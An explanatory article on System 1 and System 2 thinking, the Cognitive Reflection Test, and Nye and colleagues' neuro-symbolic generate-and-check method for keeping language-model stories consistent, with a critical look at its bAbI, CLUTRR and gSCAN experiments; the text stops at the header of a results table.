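# System 1 and System 2 in Neural Networks: The Proposal of Nye and Colleagues and Whether Language Models Can Deliberate

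## What are System 1 and System 2?

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and tends to work by association. System 2 is slow and effortful, works step by step, and can check or override a first impression. Theories that divide thinking this way are called dual-process theories. In 2021, Maxwell Nye, Michael Henry Tessler, Joshua Tenenbaum and Brenden Lake applied the distinction to artificial neural networks. They argued that networks that produce text behave like System 1, and that a small program built from explicit rules could serve as the missing System 2.

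In *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of the 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman compares two experiences. Someone who looks at a photograph of an angry woman immediately and involuntarily recognizes that she is angry. Shown 17 × 24, the same person immediately sees that it is a multiplication problem and that 123 is far too small an answer. Finding the answer, 408, takes work. The person has to recall the procedure from school, carry it out, and remember the intermediate results. The pupils dilate during this effort and contract when the person finishes or gives up.

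### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers have contrasted intuition with reflection for centuries, but modern research on reasoning goes back to a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with an A has a 3 on its back? The answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 could break the rule. According to *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), around 10 percent of people get this right. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, the symbols the rule mentions.

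Wason and Jonathan Evans noticed in 1975 that people who had merely matched the symbols later justified their choice in terms of proving the rule true or false. They concluded that something unconscious had caused the choice and that conscious reasoning had supplied a justification afterwards. Evans writes in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (2008) that the term "dual processes" first appeared in this field in the title of their paper. In *In two minds* (2003), he describes a variant of the puzzle in which the rule is "an A never has a 3 on its back". People still tend to choose A and 3, which is now correct, so a correct answer doesn't prove that someone reasoned their way to it.

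Over the next two decades, researchers proposed many more theories of this kind, mostly independently of one another. Steven Sloman, in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), contrasted an associative system, which follows similarity and closeness in time, with a rule-based system, which operates on symbols with logical content. In 1999 Keith Stanovich listed about a dozen such theories in a table and labeled the two columns neutrally as System 1 and System 2. He and Richard West went on to use these labels in their joint work. By 2004 Stanovich's list had grown to 23 theories.

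Evans adopted the labels in a 2003 review and wrote that the System 1 processes psychologists describe most often come from associative learning of the kind that neural networks produce. So psychologists were already using neural networks to describe human intuition eighteen years before Nye and colleagues made the comparison in the other direction.

Kahneman's 2011 book introduced the labels to the general public and described the two systems as if they were characters, which he knew colleagues strongly disapproved of. He meant a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" to describe mental arithmetic, not to explain how people multiply. It was shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and is unsafe to do while turning into dense traffic.

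### What defines each kind of thinking

The early tables listed many pairs of attributes: fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based, parallel and serial, biased and correct. Evans and Stanovich insist that the list was never a definition, though many readers took it for one, and they keep very little of it.

The remaining feature of System 1 is autonomy. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, without anyone having to direct attention to it. It therefore makes minimal demands on working memory, the small store in which a person briefly holds and manipulates information. For example, a literate adult reads a word on a billboard autonomously. System 2 needs working memory. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak,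 in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of type 1 and type 2 processing*, treat decoupling as the foundation of hypothetical thinking, because a person cannot work out what follows from a supposition while confusing it with a fact.

The other features on the list tend to accompany one kind of thinking or the other under the right conditions. Speed is one example, since a person can apply an explicit rule through working memory quickly and casually, and this is still System 2. Bias is another, since long practice lets a chess master find strong moves at a glance, and careful deliberation can end in a mistake. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when it offers cues that a person has learned through practice to use intuitively, and hostile when those cues are missing or when somebody has arranged them to mislead, as supermarkets do with their floor plans. Psychologists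 design most of their puzzles to be hostile, so that the intuitive answer conflicts with the correct one.

If a neural network answers quickly or makes typically human mistakes, it shares some of the features that usually accompany System 1. These features are evidence that the network resembles System 1, but they don't show that it meets the definition.

Some of the better evidence for two kinds of thinking comes from belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. They establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, but leave open whether every addictive thing is a cigarette. Yet the conclusion is true in real life, and in experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich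 report, 71 percent of participants accepted the argument as valid. Only 10 percent accepted an equally invalid argument with the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. Believability also affected judgments of valid arguments, with 89 percent accepting a believable conclusion and 56 percent an unbelievable one.

Later experimenters put participants under time pressure, or gave them something to memorise while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew. If the burdens had only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing, but they seemed to have disabled one process and left another running. Critics accept the data but dispute the inference that there are two kinds of process.

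Evans and Stanovich now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They stopped using the word "system" because it suggests two locations in the brain, whereas "System 1" covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to overlearned skills. The older labels are still in common use.

### How the two interact

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich hold a theory that Evans named default-interventionist. A quick intuitive answer comes first and serves as the default, and reflection may then intervene. To escape an intuitive error, on this account, a person has to suppress the first answer and construct a better one. Many people never try, because the first answer feels right. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who were confident of their initial answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

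In Sloman's parallel-competitive account, both kinds of process start at once, each can reach its own answer, and any conflict comes afterwards. The abstract of *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* adds that the rule-based system can suppress the associative one but not fully inhibit it. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a visual analogy. Two lines of equal length end in fins that point in different directions, and one line looks longer even after you measure them and learn that they are equal.

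These accounts are less distinct than their names suggest. Kahneman writes that both systems are active whenever we are awake, which sounds parallel. His theory is default-interventionist because System 2 normally stays in a low-effort mode, adopting intuitive suggestions with little or no change, and may not detect that anything is wrong. The accounts differ most over what happens when someone blurts out a wrong answer. In Sloman's account, a rival answer may already have been forming, while in the default-interventionist account there may have been none.

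The default-interventionist picture appeals to engineers because it resembles a system design in which one component produces an answer and another can reject it.

### The bat and the ball

The best-known problem with a tempting wrong answer takes only simple arithmetic. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Most people first think of "10 cents". Kahneman and Shane Frederick, quoted in drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), attribute this to the way the total "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents". But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10. That gives 2x = 0.10, and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

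Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. In the last problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting.

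Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the wrong answer comes first even to people who get the problem right. The predicted wrong answers far outnumbered all other wrong answers. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, and never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem easier: they guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, against a guess of 62 percent from those who answered 5 cents. And people did much better on a problem with the same structure and no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

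The test is short but hard. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, 33 percent got every question wrong and 17 percent got every question right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, fewer than half of the respondents had a perfect score.

Researchers disagree about what a low score on the CRT means. Frederick proposed the test as a measure of one type of cognitive ability, the ability to resist the first response that comes to mind. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, argue that it measures a tendency to avoid mental effort, which intelligence tests don't measure. They see the test as having an advantage over questionnaires because it records what people do rather than what they say about themselves.

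Sceptics point out that all three items are arithmetic problems, so a person may fail because of weak arithmetic rather than a lack of reflection. Some statistical analyses suggest that the CRT mostly measures general cognitive ability. People also don't always begin with the tempting wrong answer and then correct it. Many start with the correct answer, while others reflect on their first answer and still get it wrong. By some estimates, around half of research participants have seen the questions before, and they score higher. This problem can only be worse for a language model whose training text includes the puzzles and their solutions.

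A CRT error seems to be good evidence that an intuitive answer exists and went uncorrected. A correct answer is more ambiguous, since reflection, practised intuition and memory can all produce one.

### What a language model does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's output fits the examples in the training data. A neural sequence model is a network that produces a sequence, such as a text or a series of actions, one element at a time. A language model is a neural sequence model for text.

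The elements of a text are tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final token given all the tokens before it.

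Software turns a model's probabilities into text by picking one token at a time. In sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose a model gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.3 after the bat-and-ball question. If asked many times, it will answer 10 cents in about six runs out of ten. Plain sampling never changes a token after adding it, so once "10" is in the text, the model computes every later token from text that includes it.

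The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. It can include a few solved examples before the new case, and a capable model will often continue the pattern. The examples do not change the model's weights, so they have no effect on the next user's conversation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. It changes the weights, so its effects persist.

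A symbolic program, by contrast, applies explicit rules to explicit facts. For the bat and the ball, a programmer could write two conditions, that the prices in cents must add up to 110 and that the bat must cost 100 more than the ball. Given 10 as a candidate for the ball, the program computes 110 for the bat and 120 for the total, and rejects it. Given 5, it computes 105 and 110, and accepts. It gives the same results every time, and anyone can look up which condition a rejected candidate broke. But the program cannot read the puzzle. A person or another system must first translate the English sentences into the two conditions, and if that translation is wrong, the program will correctly apply the wrong conditions.

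## Why did Nye and colleagues liken neural networks to System 1?

The comparison started from a practical problem with the language models of 2021, which wrote fluent stories that contradicted themselves. A character's personality changed, or a family relationship stated in one sentence no longer held in the next. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, pointed out that people who find such an error still don't know how to fix it. Unlike an ordinary program, a network has no faulty line of code that a programmer can correct, and retraining it may be impractical.

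Nye and colleagues described the models of the time as "single systems" with weaknesses like those of human System 1. People also produce quick, associative answers that are inconsistent, but they have a second kind of thinking that catches some of them. If a model lacks only this check, an engineer could add it from outside without changing the network. Nye and colleagues also reasoned from the analogy that the added part should need no extra training, because people can reason about an unfamiliar problem without first studying examples of its contradictions.

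### Dolphins and unicorns

Two of their examples came from *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020). Brenden Lake worked on both papers. In the earlier one, he and Murphy argue that language models tie the meanings of words too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to knowledge of the world.

In one example, small changes in wording changed how a model classified dolphins. Nye and colleagues attribute this result to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but Lake and Murphy ran the dolphin sentences on BERT, a network that fills in a missing word. For "Sharks are fish but dolphins are ___", BERT gave "mammals" a probability of 0.027, ahead of "birds" at 0.013 and "fish" at 0.010. When Lake and Murphy changed "but" to "and", "birds" came first at 0.14. "Mammals" came first again for "Dolphins are ___", and "fish" came first for "A dolphin is a ___".

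The slip does little harm, because Lake and Murphy also tested GPT-2 on 31 animals, with bird, insect, mammal and fish as the possible answers. GPT-2 was right about 26 animals in the singular ("A squirrel is a ___") and 24 in the plural, and its two answers disagreed for 11 animals. These counts imply that it got 30 of the 31 right in at least one wording. The network therefore contained most of the information, but whether it produced the right answer depended on the wording.

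The unicorns come from a sample that OpenAI published to show what GPT-2 could do. The prompt described a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In GPT-2's continuation, they are named after "their distinctive horn" but described as "four-horned" in the next sentence.

These errors only loosely resemble those of human intuition, because human System 1 keeps better track of the world. Changing "but" to "and" made BERT rank birds above mammals, though nobody who knows that dolphins are mammals would change their answer because of that word. Lake and Murphy blamed learning driven mainly by pattern recognition, which is a more cautious diagnosis than likening the models to System 1. To show that a model errs as people do, Nye and colleagues needed a test on which psychologists already knew the typical human error.

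### The puzzles given to GPT-3

Nye and colleagues gave GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, the three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Because the puzzles might have been in GPT-3's training data, they also included versions with different numbers, for a total of 21 prompts.

| Puzzle | Values tried | Correct answer | Tempting answer | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball cost T together | $1.10, $1.20, $1.30, $1.70 | (T − $1) / 2 | T − $1 | Tempting answer all four times |
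| n machines make n widgets in n minutes; how long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 5 to 13 | n minutes | 100 minutes | Correct from 5 to 10, tempting from 11 to 13 |
| Lily pads cover the lake on day N; when did they cover half? | 8, 20, 24, 25, 32, 36, 48, 100 | N − 1 | N / 2 | Tempting for 20, 24, 48 and 100, otherwise blank |

When the total was $1.30, for example, GPT-3 answered that the ball cost $0.30, when the correct answer is $0.15. Overall, it gave the tempting answer eleven times, the correct answer six times, and no answer four times. Every wrong answer was the tempting one, whereas a model that was merely bad at arithmetic should have produced a wider range of wrong answers.

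Still, 21 prompts built from three puzzles provide much less evidence than 21 independent tests. Nye and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to 0, so the software always took the most probable token (greedy decoding). The answer "10 cents" therefore doesn't show whether "5 cents" was almost as probable or much less so. Generation stopped at the first line break, so a blank means only that a line break was the most probable next token. This stopping rule also left GPT-3 little room to write out any reasoning. The probes measured a first response, and people would probably do badly on their first responses too.

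The correct answers to the widget puzzle are hard to interpret because copying a number from the prompt could produce either the right answer, which appears three times in the question, or the tempting wrong answer, 100, which appears twice. The puzzle gets no harder between 10 and 11, so someone who understood it would not start failing there.

Frederick compared the bat-and-ball problem with one about a banana and a bagel, but Nye and colleagues also report no such control for GPT-3. Altering the numbers doesn't establish where the error came from either. Text on the web discusses the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem at length, so GPT-3 could have learned "subtract the dollar" as a general pattern and made the same error as people for a different reason.

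### Earlier versions of the comparison

Other researchers had already likened neural networks to System 1, but they disagreed about what should play the part of System 2.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used search as System 2 in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They worked on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their network chose a move without looking ahead, while a slower search program explored possible continuations by simulating thousands of games. The network played against itself to generate positions, the search found strong moves in them, and the network trained on those moves. The improved network then guided the search toward promising moves, and the cycle repeated.

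The network and the search helped each other. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained to imitate the search won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. Search guided by a network won 97 percent of its games against unguided search. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but giving unguided search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56 percent. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also trains its network on the results of search, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. This method suits board games because, unlike stories, they have exact rules and a clear winner.

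Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (DL, the training of networks with many layers), wanted System 2 to be a neural network too. The slides of his lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019) put "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. He wanted to keep symbolic AI's ability to handle variables and recombine small pieces of knowledge, but without hand-written rules, which cope badly with uncertainty and don't learn at scale.

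Goyal and Bengio worked this out in more detail in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. They proposed, among other things, that each piece of explicit knowledge should connect only a few variables. "If I drop the ball, it will fall" mentions very few things and still makes a strong prediction, whereas no comparable rule predicts one pixel of an image from three others. They also favoured networks made of separate modules that communicate through a narrow bottleneck modelled on working memory. They considered more data and computing power "important but insufficient", although their conclusion lists scaling up among the other ways to narrow the gap with human thinking.

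Bengio described System 1 as non-linguistic on his slide. According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, Kahneman replied at a 2020 conference that "System 1 certainly knows language" and that System 2 involves manipulating symbols. Nye and colleagues' comparison depends on Kahneman being right, because a language model would be an odd example of System 1 if language belonged to System 2.

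D'Avila Garcez and Lamb proposed a cycle between networks and logic. A network learns from data, a program extracts symbolic rules from it, and those rules then constrain further training. For example, a network that has learned to return whatever number it receives may do so only approximately, and only for numbers like those in its training data. Once someone recognizes the function as f(x) = x, a symbolic program can apply it exactly to any x. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) restates the case and adds that controlling learning in this way can offer guarantees of correctness or fairness. But d'Avila Garcez and Lamb list sound and efficient rule extraction from very large networks as an open challenge.

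Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, were more guarded, drawing only a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning. They noted that human System 1 has some common sense and a basic grasp of causes, which machine learning lacked. They wanted a hybrid that could judge how hard or risky a problem was to choose between fast and slow methods. The paper contains no experiments, only research questions, including whether a machine's System 2 has to work on one thing at a time, as a person's does.

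Nye and colleagues' proposal was modest compared with these. They took an existing network, extracted no rules from it, and added a small hand-written program that could reject the network's output.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who calls a language model "System 1" may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false. The behavioural claim is that language models make the errors typical of human System 1. The computational claim is that a network's fixed amount of computation per output rules out deliberate reasoning. The architectural claim is that reliable reasoning requires a separate symbolic program.

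To start with the behavioural claim, a typical error doesn't prove an inability, since a student who writes "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle can usually do the algebra. GPT-3 failed to halve in that puzzle, where halving is needed, but halved the number of days in the lily-pad puzzle, where halving is wrong. So it could halve. That doesn't prove it could have subtracted and then halved in one go, but a claim that it couldn't would need separate evidence. Speed doesn't show a lack of deliberation either, because a fast process can still be deliberate, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also notes.

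Human-like errors don't establish the architectural claim either. Bengio agreed that the networks of 2019 were like System 1 and concluded that researchers should build better networks.

Even if the computational claim is true, we can't use it to predict which errors a network will make. A table that lists the correct answers to the three puzzles requires only a small, fixed amount of computation per question, yet it never gives the tempting wrong answer. We also can't conclude from the claim that a symbolic module is necessary, because several runs of a network in a row might be enough for deliberation even if one run is too short.

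The architectural claim could hold even for a network that can perform every step of an argument. If the network gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a program that applies the rules exactly would be worth having. The program would be just as useful if the network's mistakes were unlike human ones. In Lake and Murphy's tests, for example, BERT classed a horse as a bird, which is not a known error of human intuition.

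Nye and colleagues clearly make the behavioural claim. They don't argue for the computational one, and they allow that a well-trained language model might keep track of such constraints by itself. On architecture, they show that a symbolic module can help, but not that one is necessary. They even suggest that a neural network could learn to do the checking by training on the module's results, with rejected sentences as examples of contradictions.

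## How does the system of Nye and colleagues work, and what did its experiments show?

Nye and colleagues' system leaves the neural network unchanged and checks its output. The network generates one sentence of a story. A second component translates the sentence into a fact, and a small hand-written program, the minimal world model, compares that fact with the story so far. If the two are consistent, the system adds the sentence to the story. Otherwise, it discards the sentence and has the network generate another. This kind of procedure is known as generate-and-check.

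### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a story says that Daniel went to the garden, Mary travelled to the office, and Daniel grabbed an apple. GPT-3 does two separate jobs in continuing it. As the proposer, it gets a prompt with ten example stories and adds one sentence to the new story. As the parser, it gets a different prompt that lists three commands (pickup, drop and go) and shows eight sentences translated into these commands. For instance, "Max journeyed to the bathroom" becomes go(Max, bathroom).

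If the proposer now produces "Mary dropped the apple there", the parser turns this into drop(Mary, apple). The world model records that Daniel holds the apple, and it has a rule that people can only drop what they hold. The sentence breaks this rule, so the system discards it and the proposer tries again. If the next attempt is "Daniel went to the patio", the parser returns go(Daniel, patio), which breaks no rule. The world model then moves Daniel to the patio along with everything he is carrying. It now records the apple as being on the patio, although no sentence mentions this, and it will reject any later sentence in which Mary picks the apple up in the office.

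The world model is a Python program of fewer than 200 lines. It requires that a person or object be in only one place at a time, and that an object have only one holder. Nobody can pick up an object that is in a different room, or go to a room they are already in. Nye and colleagues kept the world model incomplete on purpose. It tracks a few important facts and ignores the rest. If the program has no location for an object, for example, it lets anyone pick the object up.

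The world model never sees the English sentence, only the parser's translation, so its verdicts are only as good as the parsing.

The loop is a crude imitation of human reflection. Someone who checks the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle finds the total too high and can look for a lower price. When the world model rejects a sentence, the network gets no information about the reason and draws again with the same probabilities. The program also checks every sentence, whereas in the default-interventionist account of human thinking, people often accept an intuitive answer without examining it.

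### What rejection does to the probabilities

Let p(x) be the probability that the network proposes sentence x, given the story so far. The chance that a single draw passes the check is the total probability of all the acceptable sentences:

Z = sum of p(x) over every x that the world model accepts

The system accepts a particular sentence x on its k-th draw if the first k − 1 draws fail and the k-th produces x, which has probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ × p(x). Adding this up over all k gives the probability that x ends up in the story:

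p*(x) = p(x) / Z if the world model accepts x, and 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The expected number of draws is 1/Z. As an invented example, suppose the network gives "Mary dropped the apple there" a probability of 0.5, "Daniel went to the patio" 0.3, and "Mary went to the kitchen" 0.2. Rejecting the first sentence raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, and it takes two draws on average to get one of them.

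In the experiment with stories like Daniel's, the world model rejected 53.1 percent of GPT-3's sentences, so GPT-3 had to generate about 2.1 sentences (1/0.469) for each line of the finished story. Keeping the story consistent therefore took little extra sampling, at least when sentences are short.

The formula also implies that the check can't favor good sentences over dull ones, because it multiplies the probability of every acceptable sentence by the same factor. A sentence that makes no checkable claim always passes, so filtering tends to make a story vaguer. If p(x) is zero, p*(x) is also zero, so the check can't supply a sentence that the network never proposes.

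Checking line by line also gives different results from writing whole stories and discarding the inconsistent ones. Suppose two opening lines are equally probable, but the network follows the first with a consistent sentence half the time and the second only a tenth of the time. If the system discarded whole two-line stories, the first opening would be five times as common as the second among those that remained. When the system checks each line, both openings stay equally common, and it generates more candidate sentences after the second. It can therefore end up in situations that the network handles badly.

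### Stories about apples and rooms

Daniel's story is modeled on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reading tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues designed to test one skill at a time (*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, 2015). Nye and colleagues used the second task, which asks where an object is. To answer, the reader has to combine two sentences, one about who picked the object up and one about where that person is.

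GPT-3 alone answered 29.0 percent of 200 questions correctly. For comparison, Nye and colleagues tried a neural checker, using RoBERTa, an existing network trained to judge whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. GPT-3 generated ten candidate answers, and the system kept the one that RoBERTa rated most likely to follow from the story. This raised the score to 32.5 percent. When GPT-3 served as the parser and the world model supplied the answers, the score was 100 percent.

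The way the stories were made helps explain the perfect score. Weston and his co-authors generated them with a simulator, in which characters go to places and get and drop objects. The simulator's rules prevent a character from taking something that another character has, or dropping something they don't have. The world model nearly copies the part of the simulator behind this task, so once the parser has translated a story correctly, the system is almost certain to give the right answer. The language is also easy, with a vocabulary of about 150 words and a few synonyms for each verb.

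This test also doesn't involve generate-and-check. GPT-3 translated the story and the question, and the program looked up the answer, so the program had nothing to reject. The result does show that GPT-3 could read each sentence well enough for the program to answer perfectly, though GPT-3 usually failed when it had to combine the sentences itself. A later version of GPT-3 did better on the same task. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) measured 60.8 percent accuracy with a few solved examples in the prompt, and 72.2 percent when the examples also spelled out the relevant facts.

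Nye and colleagues used the loop to have GPT-3 write 50 new stories. Every story needed at least one line redrawn. In the example they print, GPT-3 had Mary take an apple that John had just picked up, and later sent John to the bedroom when he was already there. The system removed both lines. The second is clumsy, but people do write such things, and it contradicts nothing unless one adds a rule that people cannot go to a room they are already in. So the rejection rate of 53.1 percent probably overstates how often GPT-3 contradicted itself. No human judged these stories, and the claim that the finished ones are coherent rests on the world model's checks.

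### Stories about families

The next experiment used more natural text. In the benchmark *CLUTRR* (2019), a program generates a random family tree, chooses one relationship to leave out, and selects facts that imply it. Crowd workers then help turn the facts into prose. For example, a story could mention that Kristin has a son, Justin, and a mother, Carol, and the reader would have to work out how Carol is related to Justin. Nye and colleagues used only the stories, as examples of the kind of text to write, and not the questions.

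GPT-3 was an unreliable proposer for these stories and often returned an empty string. Nye and colleagues replaced it with BART, a smaller network that they fine-tuned on CLUTRR stories of two to four sentences. Their description of the method as "training-free" therefore applies to the check and not to the whole system. GPT-3 remained the parser and did better when asked for plain phrases such as "Bob is Joe's father" than for formulas such as father(Bob, Joe).

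For the world model, Nye and colleagues wrote rules about family relationships for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In one story, Robert has a brother, Antonio, and a daughter, Elsie. BART then proposed a sentence in which Antonio is Elsie's younger brother. Under the rules, a sibling of Robert's child is also Robert's child, so Antonio would be Robert's child. Siblings have the same parents, so Robert, as Antonio's brother, would be his own parent. The rules don't allow anyone to be their own ancestor, so the system rejected the sentence. It accepted one in which Elsie plays hide-and-seek with her sister Tracy.

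The system drew up to ten candidates for each sentence and counted an error if all ten failed. The stories began either with several sentences from CLUTRR or with just one, which the system then continued. Nye and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with the family rules and once with the neural checker, which rejected a sentence if it put the probability of a contradiction at 0.9 or higher.

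| Checker | Opening | Lines that passed: BART alone → with redraws | Stories that passed: BART alone → with redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family rules | From CLUTRR | 82.8% → 97.1% | 60.0% → 96.1% |
| Family rules | Mostly written by the system | 71.9% → 96.3% | 36.4% → 93.5% |
| Neural checker | From CLUTRR | 82.9% → 100% | 57.1% → 100% |
| Neural checker | Mostly written by the system | 73.3% → 98.4% | 40.2% → 94.8% |

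The rise from 36.4 to 93.5 percent is large, but each score came from the same checker that selected the sentences. Redrawing until a checker accepts a sentence raises that checker's score whether or not it can detect contradictions. A program that rejected 28.1 percent of sentences at random would accept one within ten draws almost every time. By this measure the neural checker did slightly better than the family rules, but the human study showed that this advantage meant little.

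With mostly system-written openings, the family rules rejected 28.1 percent of BART's lines. If every draw had the same independent chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.281¹⁰, or about three in a million. But 3.7 percent of lines used up all ten draws, so failures must cluster, with most lines easy to repair and a few almost impossible.

Nye and colleagues also report results for a limit of five draws, which left 5.4 percent of lines failing, against 3.7 percent with a limit of ten. If the two runs are comparable, about seven in ten of the lines that failed five times went on to fail another five. One would expect this if roughly 93 percent of BART's proposals for those lines broke the rules (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), in which case raising the limit reduces failures only slowly.

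BART may have produced few good candidates at those points, but the parser and the data could also be to blame. If GPT-3 misread an earlier sentence, Z3 would check every later proposal against a false fact. Yang and colleagues tested a later GPT-3 as a parser on 400 CLUTRR stories and attributed 21 wrong answers to parsing mistakes. In one of these stories, Watt and Celestine ask their mother whether they can play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded one of them as the other's mother. Yang and colleagues also found many errors in the original CLUTRR data, including family trees that defy common sense. If a story's opening already breaks the rules, no continuation can pass. The published figures don't separate these causes.

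### What readers preferred

Nye and colleagues recruited 101 people online to judge the system's output. They excluded 21 for failing a quiz on the instructions, missing more than one of five filler questions, or finishing too quickly. The remaining 80 read short openings and chose which of two continuations made more sense. One continuation was a sentence by BART that the checker had rejected, and the other was the first replacement that the checker had accepted. Each participant made between 20 and 26 choices, all involving the same type of opening and the same checker.

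With the family rules, participants preferred the replacement 84 percent of the time for CLUTRR openings (95 percent confidence interval 77 to 89) and 79 percent of the time for openings that the system had mostly written. With the neural checker, the figures were 51 percent (40 to 64) and 58 percent (48 to 68), neither of which differs clearly from chance.

The comparison between the two checkers is the best evidence in the paper. They rejected almost the same share of BART's lines, about 17 percent for CLUTRR openings and 27 to 28 percent for the others, and both systems generated replacements in the same way. So replacing lines can't by itself explain why readers preferred the system that used the family rules. Those rules must have removed sentences that readers also found wrong, while the neural checker mostly replaced sentences with others that were no better.

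RoBERTa's failure shows that a general-purpose contradiction detector of that period was a poor substitute for specific knowledge. Nye and colleagues used the model without training it on family stories, and compared it with rules that people had written for this task. The result doesn't show that a checker has to be symbolic, because a network trained for the job might have done better.

The percentages also apply only to disagreements, because Nye and colleagues showed people only lines where BART's first sentence had failed the check. On all other lines, the two systems would have produced the same sentence. If we count those lines as an even split, the overall preference falls to about 56 percent for CLUTRR openings (0.172 × 0.84 + 0.828 × 0.5) and 58 percent for the others. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on how often the systems disagree. A disagreement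 is more likely over a whole story than on a single line, and 40 to 64 percent of BART's stories contained at least one line that the rules rejected.

The study also does not measure how many contradictions the rules missed. People never saw a case in which BART's first sentence was wrong but passed the check. The rules cover only family relationships, so they would not have detected the contradiction if a character was vegetarian in one sentence and ordered a steak in the next.

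BART is a small network by current standards, so its results don't show how well today's models perform. Frontier reasoning models now do better on CLUTRR's original questions than the specialised system in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), which learns from answers alone how family relationships combine. Answering these questions is a different task from keeping a story consistent, but it uses the same knowledge.

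### Commands on a grid

The last experiment used gSCAN, which Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. In gSCAN, an agent on a six-by-six grid receives a command such as "walk to the big square". A network has to produce the full sequence of actions (turn left, walk, walk, and so on), and an answer counts only if every action is correct. The training data leaves out particular combinations, so the tests show whether a network can put familiar pieces together in a new way.

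Nye and colleagues took their network from *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020). The network produces an action sequence and also predicts which cell contains the target. If the actions never take the agent to the predicted cell, one of the two outputs must be wrong. The actions are more likely to be wrong, because picking one of 36 cells is easier than getting a whole sequence right.

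To check the proposed actions, the system runs them in a simulator and accepts them if the agent passes through the predicted cell and stays on the grid. The agent need not stop in that cell, because it moves further when commanded to push or pull an object. The system first tests the network's most probable sequence and, if that fails, samples up to 50 more.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct sequences without and with the check, for networks trained on 5,000, 8,000 and 20,000 examples.

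| Test | What the training data left out | 5,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
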